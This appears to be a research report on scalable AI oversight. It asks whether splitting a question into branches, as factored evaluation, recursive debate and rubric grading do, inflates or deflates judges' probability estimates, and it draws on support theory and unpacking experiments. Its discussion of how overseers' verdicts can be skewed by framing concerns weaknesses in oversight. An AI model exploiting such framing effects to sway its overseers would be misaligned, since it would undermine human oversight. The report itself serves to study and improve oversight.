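# Does breaking questions into parts distort probability judgments in AI oversight?

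## What judges estimate when oversight splits a question

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for a person to check in full. In many of its methods, an overseer splits a hard question into smaller ones, collects a judgment on each, and combines the answers into a verdict on the original. Psychologists have found that the way someone splits a question can change the answer. People often give an event a higher probability once they see a list of the ways it could happen. This finding is central to support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994. If the same thing happens in oversight, an AI system's work could look riskier or safer merely because of how the overseer split the question.

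In this report, the judge is the person or model whose assessment determines whether an AI's answer or work passes. When someone splits a question, event, task or argument into parts, each part is a branch. A subclaim is a branch that is a statement supporting a larger claim.

### Why overseers split questions

A person with limited time has to decide whether an AI system's output deserves a reward in training or a place in a working product. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, think the human reviewer is fast becoming the weak point of this process, because each generation of models produces longer and more complex outputs. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, describe an AI agent that completes a research project in the quantitative social sciences. The finished paper depends on many small choices, and some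 bad ones leave little trace, such as computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then analysing the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to grade the whole paper directly.

Splitting the question offers a way around this. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large software change written by one AI and reviewed by another. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value on a particular input, and the AI that wrote the code responds by tracing the function through that input. The reviewer then disputes what happens at one step, a call to a software library. The AI that wrote the code cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version. A human can then settle the dispute by looking up the version, without having read the rest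 of the code.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) write in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that decomposition is useful as long as people can judge each subtask correctly more easily than the main task. They regard it as an open question how far that holds for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

Results so far are mixed. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had a model break questions into subtasks, answer each one, and flag for a human any subtask on which its confidence was below 0.8. On the 191 questions where the model was least confident, human accuracy rose by 25 percentage points for questions about long texts and by 10 for a test of factual search, but did not change on three datasets about spotting deception. The researchers guess that the subtasks covered what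 a conversation was about but not whether the AI in it was deceiving anyone. Shi and colleagues used a similar procedure on 3,957 safety-related items, and the accuracy of three-person panels rose from 62.5% to 64.5%. On items that the model alone had got wrong, however, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On at least one dataset, the model had filled in nearly all the subtasks, so people were mostly reviewing its answers. Both studies scored answers as right or wrong and did not compare the probability of a whole with the probabilities of its parts, so neither shows whether splitting a question inflates probability estimates.

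### Three methods

Factored evaluation splits questions the most, giving each piece of an argument to a judge who does not see the rest. In an experiment by Ought, a non-profit research group, the judges of each step estimated the probability, from 0% to 100%, that it held, and an argument counted as valid only if every step held.

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. This need not involve any splitting. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, showed each judge a complete transcript and asked for a choice between two statements. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while the weaker models that served as judges mostly made no comparable gain and sometimes did worse. Nobody in that test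 combined separate answers about branches, so it is evidence about debate and not about decomposition. Splitting enters with recursive debate, in which the debaters break a claim into subclaims, choose one, break it up again, and stop when the piece is small enough for the judge. (In prover-estimator debate, one such protocol, one debater also assigns probabilities to the other's subclaims.)

Rubric grading has the widest use. A rubric is a list of criteria; the judge, often a language model, scores an output on each of them, and a formula turns the scores into a grade or a training reward. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the formula as a weighted sum,

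r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ,

where each s is the score on one criterion and each w its weight. The lists can grow very long. *PaperBench* (2025), a test of whether AI systems can replicate published AI research, has 8,316 lowest-level items for just 20 papers, partly because a small, precise item is easier to grade.

### Direct and recomposed estimates

A probability judgment is the number a judge gives for how likely an event is to happen or a claim is to be true. Suppose an AI system has written a change to a company's payment system, and the overseer wants to know whether the change will cause an outage within 30 days of its release. The judge answers 10%. This is a direct estimate, the probability a judge gives when asked the whole question at once.

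The overseer then lists four possible causes: a database fault, a memory leak, a clash with a partner bank's software, and anything else. Each outage counts only under the cause that started it, so the causes are mutually exclusive. The judge considers them one by one and gives each a probability of 5%. The recomposed estimate, which is the probability calculated from a judge's separate answers about the branches, is therefore 20%.

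The two figures describe the same event and cannot both be right. The judge's estimates lack coherence, which means agreement among a judge's own probabilities under the rules of probability. Calibration, by contrast, is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. For example, it rains on 70% of the days to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, compare coherence to reliability in measurement and calibration to validity. A metre rule that is really 99 centimetres long gives consistent but wrong lengths, and a judge's probabilities can likewise be coherent but poorly calibrated. An elastic rule is worse because it doesn't measure consistently, so it cannot be systematically right.

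So the gap between the direct estimate of 10% and the recomposed estimate of 20% shows that at least one is wrong, but not which one. Suppose the company could look back on a hundred similar changes that had received the same two estimates. If 18 of them had caused outages, the recomposed estimate was much more accurate, and the list had reminded the judge of dangers that the plain question didn't bring to mind. If only 8 had, the list inflated the risk. A raised estimate is a distortion only when it is further from the truth than the estimate it replaces, and finding that out requires outcomes or at least some trustworthy standard. Even before that is known, the choice of question can affect a decision. A company that blocks every change with an estimated risk above 15% would release this one based on the direct estimate and block it based on the recomposed one.

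One reason to trust the recomposed figure is that judges may go wrong mainly in the arithmetic. For example, with a little thought most people can work out the chance of drawing an ace from a pack of 52 cards, 4 in 52, and then a second ace once the first is gone, 3 in 51, but few can multiply the two in their heads to get about 0.45%. If arithmetic is the main problem, it makes sense to let judges estimate the parts and have a machine combine them. The recomposed figure may also be steadier. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* treats decomposition as a form of error control and shows when a figure recomposed from component judgments with random error is less noisy than a direct estimate.

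Random errors can cancel out, but a consistent bias in one direction does not, and Wright and colleagues warn in their 2009 chapter that recomposition will magnify it. In the payment example, a judge who overestimates each cause by 2.5 points overestimates the total by 10. Decomposition also hasn't reliably improved judgments in practice. Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988), in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*, collected real-world forecasts from 36 people and found that their recomposed forecasts were no better calibrated than their direct ones. The group was small and untrained, and the result is evidence against a general preference for decomposition but not for a general preference for direct questions.

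### Four shapes of split

How much an error in the branches affects the final figure depends on how the branches fit together. Oversight uses at least four arrangements, which are easy to confuse because they all look like lists.

Any one of the four causes is enough to produce the outage. If no two can occur together, the probability of an outage is the sum of their probabilities. If they can occur together, the sum counts the overlap more than once. Four faults at 5% each add up to 20%, but the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%, if they are independent, and only 5% if they always occur together. An overseer who adds the probabilities of overlapping causes will therefore overstate the risk through an arithmetic error, even if every individual estimate is correct.

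An argument that the change is safe usually consists of steps that must all hold. For example, the new code must compute every charge correctly, the database must be able to carry the extra load, and the partner bank's software must accept the new message format. The probability that all three hold is the product of their probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps hold, as with the second ace. If each is 95%, the result is about 86%. A judge who sees only one step cannot easily estimate such a conditional probability, and multiplying unconditional ones treats the steps as independent when they may not be. Bowkis and colleagues consider this kind of dependence an unsolved problem for oversight more generally. They imagine ten research papers that each suggest a new AI system is safe. Together the papers seem nearly decisive, but all ten share one doubtful assumption.

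An overseer can also divide up the circumstances instead of the event. The release may coincide with a sales peak, which the judge thinks 25% likely and which would bring a 22% risk of an outage; in ordinary traffic, the other 75%, the risk is 6%. The recomposed estimate weights each case by its probability:

0.25 × 22% + 0.75 × 6% = 10%.

This is the law of total probability. The result is an average, so if the weights sum to one, it cannot fall below the lowest conditional probability or rise above the highest, however many cases the overseer names. *Latent Coherence* (2026) applies the same law to language models. In one family of test items, the model gets an inspection log with three possible causes of a fault, and the paper compares the model's direct answer with the average over the three. Each cause in the log has a weight and a separate conditional risk, whereas in the payment example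 the judge's 5% for a memory leak already includes the chance that a leak occurs.

Checklists don't come with a rule for combining their items, so someone has to choose one, such as requiring every item to pass, tolerating a failure or two, or taking a weighted sum. In Li and colleagues' debate protocol, all parties agree at the outset on a simple rule for turning answers about subclaims into an answer about the main claim. The rule may require every subclaim to hold, or only a majority. This choice can greatly affect how many errors on individual items change the verdict. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) points out that if ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of correct outputs, and do so independently, only about 60% of correct outputs pass all ten. In the paper's test on computer security reports, a checklist written by a model passed 5.6% of the correct reports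 when every item had to pass and 69.4% when one failure was allowed, with the judge's answers to the items unchanged. The main problem was items that asked for content the task had never required.

A checklist may also produce a grade, such as a weighted sum of scores, instead of a probability. A grade of seven out of ten can't be inconsistent with the laws of probability, even if it differs from the judge's opinion of the work as a whole. Comparing the grade with a direct estimate requires knowing how often outputs with that grade turn out to be good.

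### The argument for concern

The worry that decomposition distorts probability judgments in oversight comes down to an argument with four premises:

1. Listing the parts of an event or claim raises judges' estimates of the whole.
2. Oversight methods list parts in the sense that produces this effect.
3. The judges that oversight relies on, human or model, share the tendency.
4. The rule that combines their answers does not remove the increase.

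If all four premises hold for a method, its estimates will be higher than the same judges' direct estimates. Whether they are also less accurate is a separate question. If any premise is false for a method, the argument does not apply to it, though the method may have other faults. The following sections test each premise.

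## Why naming the parts of an event raises its judged probability

The first premise rests mostly on experiments in which people judged the same event under different descriptions. In the best known, Tversky and Koehler asked about causes of death in the United States. When people were asked only about natural causes, their average estimate was 58%. When people were asked about the parts separately, they gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to all other natural causes, a total of 73%. The three categories together cover the same deaths as "natural causes", so the totals ought to match. The higher total happens to be nearer the truth, because more than nine in ten American deaths have natural causes.

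### Support belongs to descriptions

Ordinary probability theory assigns probabilities to events, so two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. *Support Theory* (1994), in which Tversky and Koehler explained results like the one above, drops this requirement. It describes how people judge probability, without implying that they should judge it this way.

The theory attaches probabilities to descriptions of events, which psychologists call hypotheses. A packed description, such as "homicide", presents the event as a whole, while an unpacked description of the same event names its parts, as in "homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger". A description's support is the strength of the evidence a judge sees for it. Support can come from data, such as the local homicide rate, or from an impression, such as how closely a student resembles the stereotype of an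 engineer (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997, *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*).

Suppose that exactly one of two hypotheses, A and B, is true. The judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of the total support:

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Here s(A) is the support for A. A is the focal hypothesis, the one the question asks about, and B is the alternative. The probability depends only on the ratio of the two supports, so supports of 2 and 18 give the same probability as 1 and 9.

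The rest of the theory concerns what happens to support when someone unpacks a description. If A₁ and A₂ cannot both be true and together cover everything in A, then in general

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, illustrate this with a man called Joe who may fly to Miami this year. People tend to find more support for "Joe will fly to Miami for business or for pleasure" than for "Joe will fly to Miami", although the event is the same. This is called implicit subadditivity. They also tend to find more support in total when they evaluate the business trip and the pleasure trip separately than when they evaluate "business or pleasure" together, which is called explicit subadditivity.

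Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky added explicit subadditivity in 1997. They suggested that a person judging a list may start with an estimate for one item and then raise it too little to account for the others. In both forms, subadditivity means that people judge the whole to be less probable than its parts taken together. There are exceptions; for example, listing untypical parts can lower an estimate.

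### The outage in numbers

In the payment example, suppose the judge assigns support of 1 to "an outage" and 9 to "no outage". The direct estimate is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%.

The overseer now asks how likely an outage is from a database fault, a memory leak, a clash with the partner bank's software or any other cause. If naming the causes raises the support from 1 to 1.5, the estimate becomes 1.5 / (1.5 + 9), or about 14%. The whole increase is implicit subadditivity, because the judge has still answered only one question.

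Next the overseer asks about each cause separately. Suppose each has support of 0.5, for a total of 2. When the judge considers a memory leak, the alternative includes both no outage and an outage from one of the other three causes. The judge treats this alternative as a single packed possibility, with support of 9.5. The estimate for a memory leak is therefore 0.5 / (0.5 + 9.5), or 5%, and the estimates for the four causes add up to 20%.

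The recomposed estimate is twice the direct one, for two reasons. When judged one at a time, the four causes together get twice as much support as "an outage" did. The packed alternative also gets too little support. If the judge had given full weight to the other three causes, the alternative's support would have been 9 + 1.5 = 10.5, and each cause would have received about 4.5%, for a total of about 18%. In this example, most of the increase therefore comes from the extra support for the causes, and only a little comes from packing everything else together. The numbers are invented, and the inequalities determine only the direction of the change, so its size in practice has to be measured by experiment.

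The formula also has an easily tested implication for whether answers sum to 100%. If the overseer asks the judge for the probability of no outage, the answer is 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%. This and the 10% for an outage sum to 100% because both questions compare the same two descriptions and so divide by the same total. With three or more hypotheses, the alternative in each question combines a different set of branches, so the totals differ and the answers can sum to more than 100%.

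### Doctors and search planners

In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested both predictions using the case of a 67-year-old retired farmer admitted to hospital with a heart attack. Each of 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University estimated the probability of only one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but the averages add up to 164% (95% confidence interval 134% to 194%).

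The researchers then gave the same case to 149 medical students in Toronto. Half estimated the probability that the farmer would survive his stay in hospital, and half the probability that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, for a total of 99%. If people overrated whatever a question asked about, both figures would have been too high and the total would have exceeded 100%. Brenner and Koehler make the same point about judgments that compare one named possibility with another, which also typically total 100%. However, Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found two-way totals both above and below 100% and revised the formula to allow for them.

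In the Tel Aviv study, every group's average was already higher than the frequency in the medical literature, so naming the parts moved estimates further from the truth. For causes of death, by contrast, the parts summed to a figure closer to the truth.

The Tel Aviv physicians showed the effect despite their expertise, and Koehler and colleagues cite similar results for options traders. A small study by Hill (2012), *Cognition in the woods*, is more informative about oversight because it separates two effects that a single total combines. Hill interviewed 32 men at a search and rescue conference who had planned an average of about 26 searches for missing people. Each looked at a map and heard about a deer hunter who had failed to meet his partner. The planners estimated the probability that the hunter was inside a marked search area and the probability that he had left it. Half of them then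 considered five segments of the area one by one, while the other half considered five ways he could have left. Everyone then repeated both overall estimates.

| What the planner split | First estimate of the whole | Sum of the five parts | Second estimate of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter inside the search area | 81–82% | 107% | 85% |
| Hunter outside the search area | 19% | 72% | 22% |

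Among the planners who considered the ways out, the parts added up to almost four times the first estimate of the whole, but the second estimate of the whole was only 3 points higher than the first. For 25 of the 32 planners, the parts added up to more than their own first estimate, but only 11 raised their estimate of the whole after considering the parts. The two groups did move in opposite directions, and the difference between them was statistically significant, though only narrowly (p = 0.038).

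This difference matters for oversight. If a method shows the judge a list and then asks for one overall probability, the list affects the answer only if the judge changes his or her mind about the whole, which most of Hill's planners didn't do. A method that collects a probability for each branch and adds them up uses the sum, where the inflation was large. The small shift in the planners' overall estimates may not be a general limit, though, because they had just told an interviewer their first figure and may have been reluctant to depart from it. A judge who sees the list before giving any estimate has no such figure to defend. The sums for the ways out also varied widely between planners, with a standard deviation of 58 points, so the average of 72% describes few of them well.

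Experience made no clear difference. Of the 16 planners who had worked on the most searches, 8 raised their overall estimate after splitting it, compared with 3 of the 16 who had worked on the fewest, but in a sample this small the difference could be chance. The hunter was fictional, so no one could check whether the revised estimates were more accurate.

The effect can also extend to quantities other than probabilities. In three studies of travel choices, *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) found that unpacking raised people's estimates of carbon dioxide emissions. The third study reproduced the results only when people gave emissions as a percentage, not in metric tons. Unpacking may therefore not raise other numbers a judge might supply, such as a count of likely bugs or the cost of a failure.

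### Forgotten parts, neglected parts and hints

The inequalities describe a pattern but don't explain it. One explanation is memory, since a judge who hears "an outage" may not think of memory leaks until a list mentions them. Another is attention, where the judge knows about memory leaks but gives them little weight until the question names them. Redelmeier and colleagues compare the result to measuring a coastline, whose measured length increases as the map becomes more detailed.

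The memory explanation cannot cover every case. The four outcomes in the Tel Aviv study were intervals of survival time, and physicians already know that a man with a heart attack might live for less than a year or for more than ten. In an experiment by Koehler and colleagues, the instructions told everyone that a student majored in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, so participants didn't have to remember the possibilities. The instructions also pointed out that giving one major a 35% chance meant giving the other three combined 65%. Totals still exceeded 100% for 108 of the 115 participants.

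Unpacking an event can improve a judgment by reminding the judge of a forgotten danger. When it draws attention to a familiar danger, the extra weight may reflect only the wording, but it can also correct for a judge who remembered the danger and gave it too little weight. Few adults have forgotten that people die of cancer and heart disease, yet naming them brought the estimated total for natural causes closer to the true figure.

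A third explanation is that people raise their estimates because they take the choice of question as a hint, which is often sensible. A doctor who hears a colleague ask about ectopic pregnancy, for example, may assume that the colleague has a reason for asking. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that such hints may contribute but argue that they cannot be the whole explanation. A hint should also raise the estimate in two-way questions, but there the total was 99%. The Tel Aviv physicians also knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, so a physician could infer little from being asked about one of them.

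The third reason comes from a check by Tversky and Koehler. They asked people to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with exactly that many children, so nobody could suppose the researchers had picked the number because it was likely. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

This is strong evidence that the effect can occur without a hint, but it doesn't show that judges should ignore hints. In oversight, the list of branches is seldom random. An AI reviewer that names a memory leak may have found code that fails to release memory. If so, a judge who raises their estimate of the risk from 10% to 14% may be responding to new information. To measure how much of the increase comes from the wording alone, an experimenter would have to make the choice of branches uninformative, as Tversky and Koehler did.

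Martin Hilbert proposed a rival account in 2012, in which noise in converting evidence into estimates can produce subadditivity without any role for memory or attention. An error in judging a very unlikely event has more room to go up than down, so estimates of many small branches, and their sum, will tend to be too high. Noise could also leave two-way totals at about 100%, because an overestimate of the less likely side would be offset by an underestimate of the other. The telephone check does not count against this account either. The finding that totals grow as the evidence gets stronger is harder for it to explain, since one would expect noise to matter most when there is little evidence.

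### Evidence that fits every branch

Suppose investigators know that one of four causes started an outage. They then find error messages that would be equally likely under all four. In probability theory, the four probabilities must add up to 1, so evidence that favors no cause leaves them all unchanged. Support has no fixed total, so the messages can make every cause look more plausible, and people then give each one a higher probability. Koehler and colleagues call this the enhancement effect.

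Their explanation concerns the attention that a judge pays to the alternatives. Let w be the fraction of the alternatives' combined support that survives when the judge packs them together. If w is 1, nothing is lost and the four probabilities sum to 100%. Koehler and colleagues propose that w falls as the support for the focal hypothesis rises:

w = 1 − b × s(A),

where b is a positive constant. Suppose that all four causes have the same support s and that b × s is 0.2. Then w is 0.8, and each cause gets

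s / (s + 0.8 × 3s) = 1 / 3.4, or about 29%.

The total is 118%. If new evidence doubles the support for every cause, w falls to 0.6, each cause gets 1 / 2.8, or about 36%, and the total rises to 143%. If w were fixed at 0.8, the total would stay at 118%, because the doubling would cancel out.

According to Brenner and Koehler, w might behave like this because the better the focal hypothesis looks, the less carefully people unpack its rivals. In their election example, people considering whether a popular incumbent will win think of reasons he might lose, such as rumours about his business dealings, but don't consider the strengths of each challenger. When they consider an outsider, they think of the stronger candidates one by one.

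The experiment with the four majors tested this idea by telling participants one course that a student had taken and asking them to estimate the probability of a particular major. Each person answered 16 questions, one for every pairing of four courses with four majors. The questions came in a mixed order and used different student names, to avoid prompting participants to make their answers sum to 100%. A separate group of 46 students rated how closely each course was related to each major on a scale from 0 to 10. Statistics scored between 6.2 and 8.7 for the four majors and Western civilisation between 5.8 and 7.3, while French literature and modern physics never scored above 3.5. As predicted, the total probability across the four majors was higher for statistics and Western civilisation, the two courses related to all of them. Total probabilities also rose when the researchers described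 a murder with five suspects and then made every suspect look more suspicious.

Some older theories of belief predict the opposite. In Glenn Shafer's theory of belief functions, a person can leave part of their belief uncommitted, so the probabilities of exclusive hypotheses sum to at most 100%, and the sum rises toward 100% as evidence accumulates. Koehler and colleagues point out that their data don't fit this pattern, although Shafer's theory proposes how people should reason more than it describes how they do.

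The enhancement effect suggests that recomposed estimates might be most inflated when evidence is plentiful but doesn't distinguish between the branches. If an AI system's work contains a lot of material that looks suspicious on any theory of what went wrong, a judge who considers the theories one at a time may find each of them likely, which would inflate the total.

### Unpacking the other side

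In the formula, the support for the alternative appears only in the denominator, so increasing it lowers the probability of the focal hypothesis. Suppose the overseer leaves "an outage" packed but unpacks "no outage" into three cases: the new code works as intended, tests catch a fault before release, or a fault gets through and an engineer reverses the change in time. If this list raises the support for "no outage" from 9 to 12, the estimate for an outage falls from 10% to 1 / 13, or just under 8%. Listing ways to succeed therefore makes the work look safer, through the same tendency that inflates a risk when the overseer lists ways to fail.

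Redelmeier and colleagues observed this when they gave 59 junior doctors at Stanford the case of a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list, which also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. With the short list, "none of the above" received 50% on average. With the long list, the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" together received 69%, and the estimate for gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. The researchers had told all the doctors that their answers should add up to 100%, which constrains the total but does not prevent the list from affecting how doctors divide it.

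The outage and actress examples both involve judgments of probability, but an overseer ultimately needs to make a decision. Redelmeier and colleagues found some effect on decisions too. They described a patient with lupus, a fever and a headache to 148 medical students and added a sentence saying that many diagnoses were possible. For one group, the sentence mentioned only sinusitis, for which doctors do not normally order a brain scan. For the other, it also named four more serious conditions, including bleeding around the brain. In the first group, 20% of students recommended a scan, compared with 32% in the second. The hint explanation is harder to dismiss here, because a student could reasonably take the mention of bleeding as advice to check for it. *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* found a weaker link in its travel setting. Unpacking raised estimates of emissions but affected whether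 people switched to the train only indirectly, through their stated intentions.

Unpacking the alternative lowers the focal estimate, so it can also help correct overconfidence. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend it to doctors who have settled on one diagnosis. Hill suggests that search planners begin with the ways a missing person could have left the area, because extending the search too late is a common reason for not finding someone in time. He also warns that planners who dwell on the ways out may abandon the original area too soon, which is a risk because searchers often miss people on the first or even the second pass. As a compromise, he proposes that half the planners unpack the possibility that the person left the area and the other half unpack the possibility that the person stayed.

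## When naming the parts lowers the estimate, or only their number matters

Naming some of the possibilities a description covers can make people judge it less probable. *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) recounts an earlier experiment in which students gave a lower probability to death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" than to death from a natural cause, although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. This is an example of superadditivity, which means that people judge the whole to be more probable than its parts taken together. The result conflicts with support theory, which assumes that a list can add support to a description but cannot take any away. The advice to doctors and search planners likewise assumes that naming a possibility makes people take it more seriously.

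### Examples that crowd out better ones

The 2001 paper's own experiment involved 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States. One item described Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves playing with her stuffed animals. Some students estimated the probability that Sarah hates some types of pets, as opposed to loving all pets. For others, the question included a typical example ("tarantulas or some other types of pets") or an untypical one ("horses or some other types of pets"). A child who hates any type of pet fits all three descriptions, so the answers should match. Across the seven items analysed, the average estimate was 56.2% with no example, 57.3% with a typical example and 44.6% with an untypical one.

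Two more groups answered the plain question after spending a minute memorising a list of words that included the example. Their estimates averaged 55.1% for typical examples and 55.0% for untypical ones. So having horses in mind made no difference by itself, and the estimate fell only when the question mentioned them.

The researchers explain this by how people think about categories. Someone who hears "pets that Sarah hates" thinks of a few typical cases rather than every kind of pet, and judges by those. Tarantulas are among the cases that come to mind anyway, so naming them changes nothing. Naming horses makes people consider an animal that few children hate, possibly instead of the spiders and snakes they would have thought of otherwise. On this narrow-interpretation account, a named example may replace the ones a judge would have thought of unprompted, whereas in support theory it is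 added to them.

Students who read about horses may have thought the question was about a different, stranger category. Every version stated the alternative, "as opposed to loving all pets", which makes that misreading less likely, but a hurried reader could still have made it. The evidence is also fairly thin, with about 32 students per group and only seven items, although the drop for untypical examples was statistically significant across students and across items.

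Hadjichristidis and colleagues also suggest that people sometimes average the support for the items on a list instead of adding it. If tarantulas have support of 8 and horses 2, the sum is 10 but the average is 5, less than tarantulas have alone. As evidence they cite an experiment about Linda, an outspoken and socially conscious single woman. People found more support for "Linda is a journalist" than for "Linda is a journalist or a realtor", even though the second statement is true whenever the first is. This happened when people judged Linda from her description, but not when they judged how likely a randomly chosen American was to have one of these jobs. If that difference holds generally, an odd example would do less harm in a question about how often software changes fail than in one about a particular change.

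Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found the same pattern. For example, they compared the estimated probability that a businessman does business with a European country to the estimate for "England, France, or some other European country". Naming typical examples like these had no effect, but naming atypical ones lowered the estimate. Although Rottenstreich had helped develop support theory, he and his colleagues concluded that the theory as it stood could not account for these results.

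Untypical examples don't always lower estimates, however. *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai, reports that Sloman's group predicted and found that the effect also depends on how much support the example has compared with the ones it displaces. "Pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" made death from disease seem less likely, presumably because people would otherwise have thought of more common causes of death. But an untypical example with strong support raises the estimate. In the payment example, naming a solar storm should lower the estimate. Few judges would think of the clocks going back as a cause of an outage either, but naming it should raise the estimate if the new code handles time zones badly and the clocks go back next week.

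In six studies, Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, found that unpacking often made an event seem less likely, especially when people could already call the details to mind easily. Longer descriptions are harder to take in, and people apparently treat that difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely. This would lower estimates even for typical examples, for which Sloman's group found no change. The two results may be compatible if the extra effort usually offsets a small gain in attention, and the wording determines which effect is larger.

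All of these experiments compared answers to a single question about the whole event, so they cast doubt on implicit subadditivity, the rise in one overall estimate when its description names parts. That effect was never very dependable. Hadjichristidis and colleagues point out in their 2001 paper that Rottenstreich and Tversky predicted it for three problems and observed it in two. The experiments don't cast doubt on the much larger totals that appear when people estimate each part separately and someone adds up the answers, as with the Tel Aviv physicians.

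Those totals can also be too low. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, report conditions in which people's probabilities for a complete set of exclusive possibilities sum to less than 100%. They explain totals both above and below 100% as the result of people judging the evidence for a hypothesis and turning that judgment into a probability. Suppose one judge estimates the probability that an obscure software library is faster than its rival, and another estimates the probability that it is slower or equally fast. If neither knows of any evidence for the possibility they were asked about, both might answer 40%, for a total of 80%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues revised support theory's formula partly to allow for such low totals.

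An overseer who splits a question into branches on which the judge has no evidence could therefore get a recomposed estimate that is too low. This fits with Koehler's enhancement effect, described earlier, in which totals rise when evidence supports every branch.

### Varied and similar examples

Two lists of equally typical examples can produce different estimates. In one pair of lists from their experiments, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai described an Italian businessman's destination as "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city" or as "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city". They had matched the cities for typicality and plausibility in pilot studies, so the main difference was that the three cities named in the first list are all in eastern Europe.

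People gave higher estimates for varied lists than for lists of similar examples. The difference was between 5 and 6 percentage points in each of three experiments, in which 56, 131 and 494 people gave estimates for the two kinds of list. In the smallest experiment, another 30 people saw no examples, and their average estimate fell between the other two. By this measure, listing examples can slightly raise the estimate for an event if they are varied and slightly lower it if they are similar.

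The cause of this effect is unknown. People who read about three eastern cities may take the question to be about eastern Europe. A separate test found some narrowing of this kind for 3 of the 12 items, but the effect on probabilities was about the same for the other nine. A varied list might also bring more kinds of example to mind. People did name examples from slightly more subcategories after seeing varied lists, 2.99 on average against 2.76, but this didn't account for their higher estimates. For an overseer, the effect suggests that an outage would seem less likely if the listed causes were three kinds of database fault than if they were a database fault, an expired certificate and an engineer's mistake, even if all six causes were equally plausible.

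### Equal shares as a starting point

In the experiments so far, the content of the list mattered. In 2003, Craig Fox and Rottenstreich showed that judges also respond to how many possibilities a question suggests. They asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the next week, and others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. The questions are equivalent, but the first suggests two possibilities, that Sunday is the hottest day or that it isn't, while the second suggests seven, one for each day. Someone who hasn't seen a forecast might therefore start from 1/2 for the first question and 1/7 for the second.

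Psychologists call this starting value the ignorance prior, which gives each of n branches a probability of 1/n. When estimates stay close to these equal shares, they change with how the question divides the possibilities, an effect called partition dependence.

Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, summarise the original results and repeat most of the experiments. In the study with the Sunday question and two others like it, 49% of answers to the many-way wording matched 1/n, versus 19% for the yes-or-no wording. Another question was whether the warmest day would fall on a weekday. The yes-or-no wording again suggests 50%, but counting days suggests 5/7, or 71%. The average estimates were 61% and 72%, respectively. So counting more possibilities can raise or lower an estimate, depending on how many of them belong to the event.

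Knowing something about the case reduced the effect but did not remove it. Participants read that a company would offer jobs to 10 of its 100 applicants, and saw part of a letter describing one of them, K.T., as cheerful, bright and hardworking but somewhat set in her ways. The median estimate of her chance of getting an offer was 40% when the question was worded as a yes-or-no matter, and 23% when it was worded as a comparison with the other applicants.

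Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, examined the same problem in professional practice, where analysts decide which events an expert should assess. They suggest that the expert starts from equal shares and then adjusts too little for what he or she knows. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a model in which an estimate is a weighted combination of the support for an event and its equal share. In a simplified form,

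estimate = (1 − w) × e + w × k/n,

where e is the probability that the evidence alone would suggest to the judge, n is the number of branches, k is the number that belong to the event, and w is the weight on equal shares.

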